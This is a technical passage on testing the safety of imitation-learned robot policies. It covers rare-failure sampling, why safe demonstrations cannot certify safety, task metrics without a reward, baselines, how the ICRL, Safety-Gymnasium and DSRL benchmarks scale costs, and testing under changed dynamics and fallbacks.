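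The tester has to know where to look for failures or use a program that searches for them. Such programs can concentrate on the first failures they find and miss others. In a test problem with three separate failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows that a standard method could miss the third region, which made its estimate of the failure probability wrong. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that automated searches for failures usually cover only part of the failure space. A tester can reduce this risk by keeping some ordinary runs in the mixture, as in the ice example, so that every situation has some chance of appearing, but the result still holds only for the simulator.

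### What recorded data alone can show

A designer who can't run the policy might try to estimate its unsafe probability from recordings of another driver. The usual method is again importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions. The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it soon becomes extreme. Suppose the new policy always takes one action, and the recorded driver took that action half the time. Each matching step doubles the weight, but the chance that a recorded run matches for all 64 steps is 1 in 2⁶⁴. In practice no recording would match, so the data would provide no information about the new policy's long runs.

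If the demonstrations contain no failures, any weighting of them gives an estimated unsafe probability of zero. The 10,000 safe demonstrations from the 8 × 8 grid give that estimate even for the policy whose true unsafe probability was 82.6%. Recordings can help rule out bad policies, such as one that chooses an action that led to an accident in the data, but they can't replace test runs as evidence that a new policy is safe.

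### Measuring the task when no reward is given

A robot that never leaves its starting point can have a low unsafe probability, so the designer also has to measure how well the policy does the task. Without a reward function, the designer can use the distance between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's, which limits the loss relative to the expert under every reward in the linear class. Estimates from finite data differ even for a perfect copy, so a tester can split the expert's recordings into two halves and use the distance between them as a baseline. If the policy is about as far from the expert as the halves are from each other, after allowing for the number of runs, the data show no difference between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's.

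The distance also penalises a policy for being safer than its expert. When the delivery robot takes the detour and its expert drives straight, the whole distance of 0.9 comes from the robot avoiding the ditch. It is therefore better to compute the distance over only the task features and report the unsafe probability separately.

The second measure is task completion, such as reaching the depot within 20 steps. The designer has to define completion, but this is much easier than writing a reward for every state. An agent in the 8 × 8 grid can cross an unsafe cell and still reach the goal, so the report should give separate counts for runs that were safe and complete, safe but incomplete, and unsafe. Judged by completion rate alone, a robot that finishes 95% of its runs but crosses an unsafe cell in a third of them would look better than one that finishes 90% safely.

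In simulation, researchers can also score the policy with a reward hidden from the learner, as Burnwal and colleagues did with SafeMIL. The score is precise, provided nobody uses the hidden reward to choose the learner's settings. A researcher who tries ten settings and keeps the one with the highest hidden reward has given the learner information that a real designer would not have.

### Baselines

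The most useful baselines are the expert, a policy trained by plain imitation, and the safest possible policy. The expert's probability of being unsafe shows whether a perfect copy would pass the safety test. The tester should measure it on fresh, unselected runs, because demonstrations often leave out failures.

Comparing the safety method with plain imitation of the same recordings, by behavioural cloning or ordinary apprenticeship learning, shows how much safer the method makes the policy and how much task performance it loses. The comparison is fair only if both methods have the same information. Seo and colleagues compared DexDICE with methods that normally require rewards and costs. They gave those methods only estimates of the rewards and costs, derived from the same recordings that DexDICE used.

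Comparing a learned policy's unsafe probability with that of the safest possible policy makes it easier to interpret. In cart-pole, the safest policy let the pole fall, so a learner can achieve a low unsafe probability there by failing the task. In an environment where even the safest policy has a 6% unsafe probability, a learner that reaches 7% has done well.

### How the benchmarks score safety

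Public benchmarks save researchers from building their own tests, but most don't measure the unsafe probability. An exception is the ICRL benchmark in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which includes simulated robots, grids and a highway simulation based on recorded traffic. Nobody knows the exact rules that real drivers follow, so the researchers added their own rules and trained artificial experts to obey them. A typical rule forbids a walking robot from going too far in the direction where it moves most easily and so gets the most reward.

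The cost in this benchmark is 1 for a step that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The first of its two scores is the proportion of runs that break the rule at least once, which estimates the unsafe probability. The second is the reward collected before the first violation. A robot that earns 10 points per step for 100 steps but breaks the rule at step 31 scores 300, not 1,000.

In the benchmark's standard version, the demonstrations make the trained experts look safer than they are, because the researchers kept only the runs without a violation. Zhou and Li's grid has the same flaw. The benchmark can also include the violating runs, so researchers can test how much this matters.

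Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated robot tasks with costs for actions such as exceeding a speed limit, entering a hazardous area or touching an obstacle. DSRL, the collection of recordings used to test SafeMIL, OSIL and DexDICE, covers Safety-Gymnasium and two other families of tasks. Both measure safety by the total cost of an episode. Researchers who use DSRL then rescale the results, but not all in the same way.

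| | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest return | Cost divided by the limit, safe if the average is at most 1 |
| SafeMIL | 0 for a random policy and 1 for the reference policy | Cost minus that of the reference policy |

If a policy has an average cost of 30, the limit is 20 and the reference policy's cost is 35, the first policy's cost is 1.5 on the first scale (30/20), which counts as unsafe. On the second scale it is −5 (30 − 35), which looks better than the reference. Papers therefore need to report the unscaled costs too.

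As with any limit on expected cost, the average doesn't show how many runs were unsafe. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step costs 0 or 1, and the average cost is 19, within a limit of 20. Every run might contain 19 unsafe steps, or 1.9% of runs might be unsafe throughout. The policy passes in both cases, but its unsafe probability is 100% in the first and 1.9% in the second. SafeMIL's third score, the average cost in the worst fifth of runs, would be 19 in the first case and 95 in the second, which shows that the cases differ but not how many runs were unsafe. A researcher can get that number from the same runs by recording whether the cost of each was above zero.

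Averaging over tasks can also hide safety violations. In the 38-task comparison, DexDICE's average scaled cost on the nine driving tasks was 0.69, well below the limit of 1, but its cost exceeded the limit on two of them.

### Changing the conditions

A test result applies to the conditions under which the policy was run. For many robots, the most important change in conditions is a change in dynamics, caused for example by a wet floor or a heavier load. Liu and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that policies learned by direct imitation are particularly hard to transfer to environments with different dynamics. In the CoCoRL experiments, copied policies broke the limits after such a change, while replanned ones stayed safe. To test how policies handle changed dynamics, the ICRL benchmark includes versions of its tasks with random noise in the dynamics.

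A small change in the environment can make a policy break a safety bound. On dry ground, the robot on the narrow path beside the ditch falls in within four steps with probability 12.1%, which meets a 15% bound. If rain raises its chance of slipping onto the verge at each step from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers its chance of staying on the path from 0.3 to 0.2, the probability of falling in rises to 17.0%, so the same policy breaks the bound.

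The tester should list the changes in advance and report a separate result for each, because a single average would depend on how many wet and dry runs the tester included. If each of five conditions gets 59 runs, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could be nearly 25%. If each gets 90 runs, or 450 in total, and must have no failures to pass, the chance is at most 5%.

Many systems have a fallback, such as a run-time filter or a controller that stops the robot. Tests with the fallback on show how safe the whole system is, and tests with it off, at least in simulation, show how much the policy has learned. A run counts as safe but incomplete if the fallback stops the robot before the task is finished. The report should also give the share of runs and steps in which the fallback acted. If it acts in 5% of runs on dry ground and 40% on wet ground, the policy works poorly on wet ground,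 even if no run has been unsafe yet.

The fallback may have had very little testing. If it acted in only 10 of 100 safe runs, those ten runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to 26% when the robot needs it. The fallback can also have no safe action to choose, as can happen with DexDICE's filter. A tester can add runs that start in the states where the fallback takes over, so it gets as many trials as the policy does.
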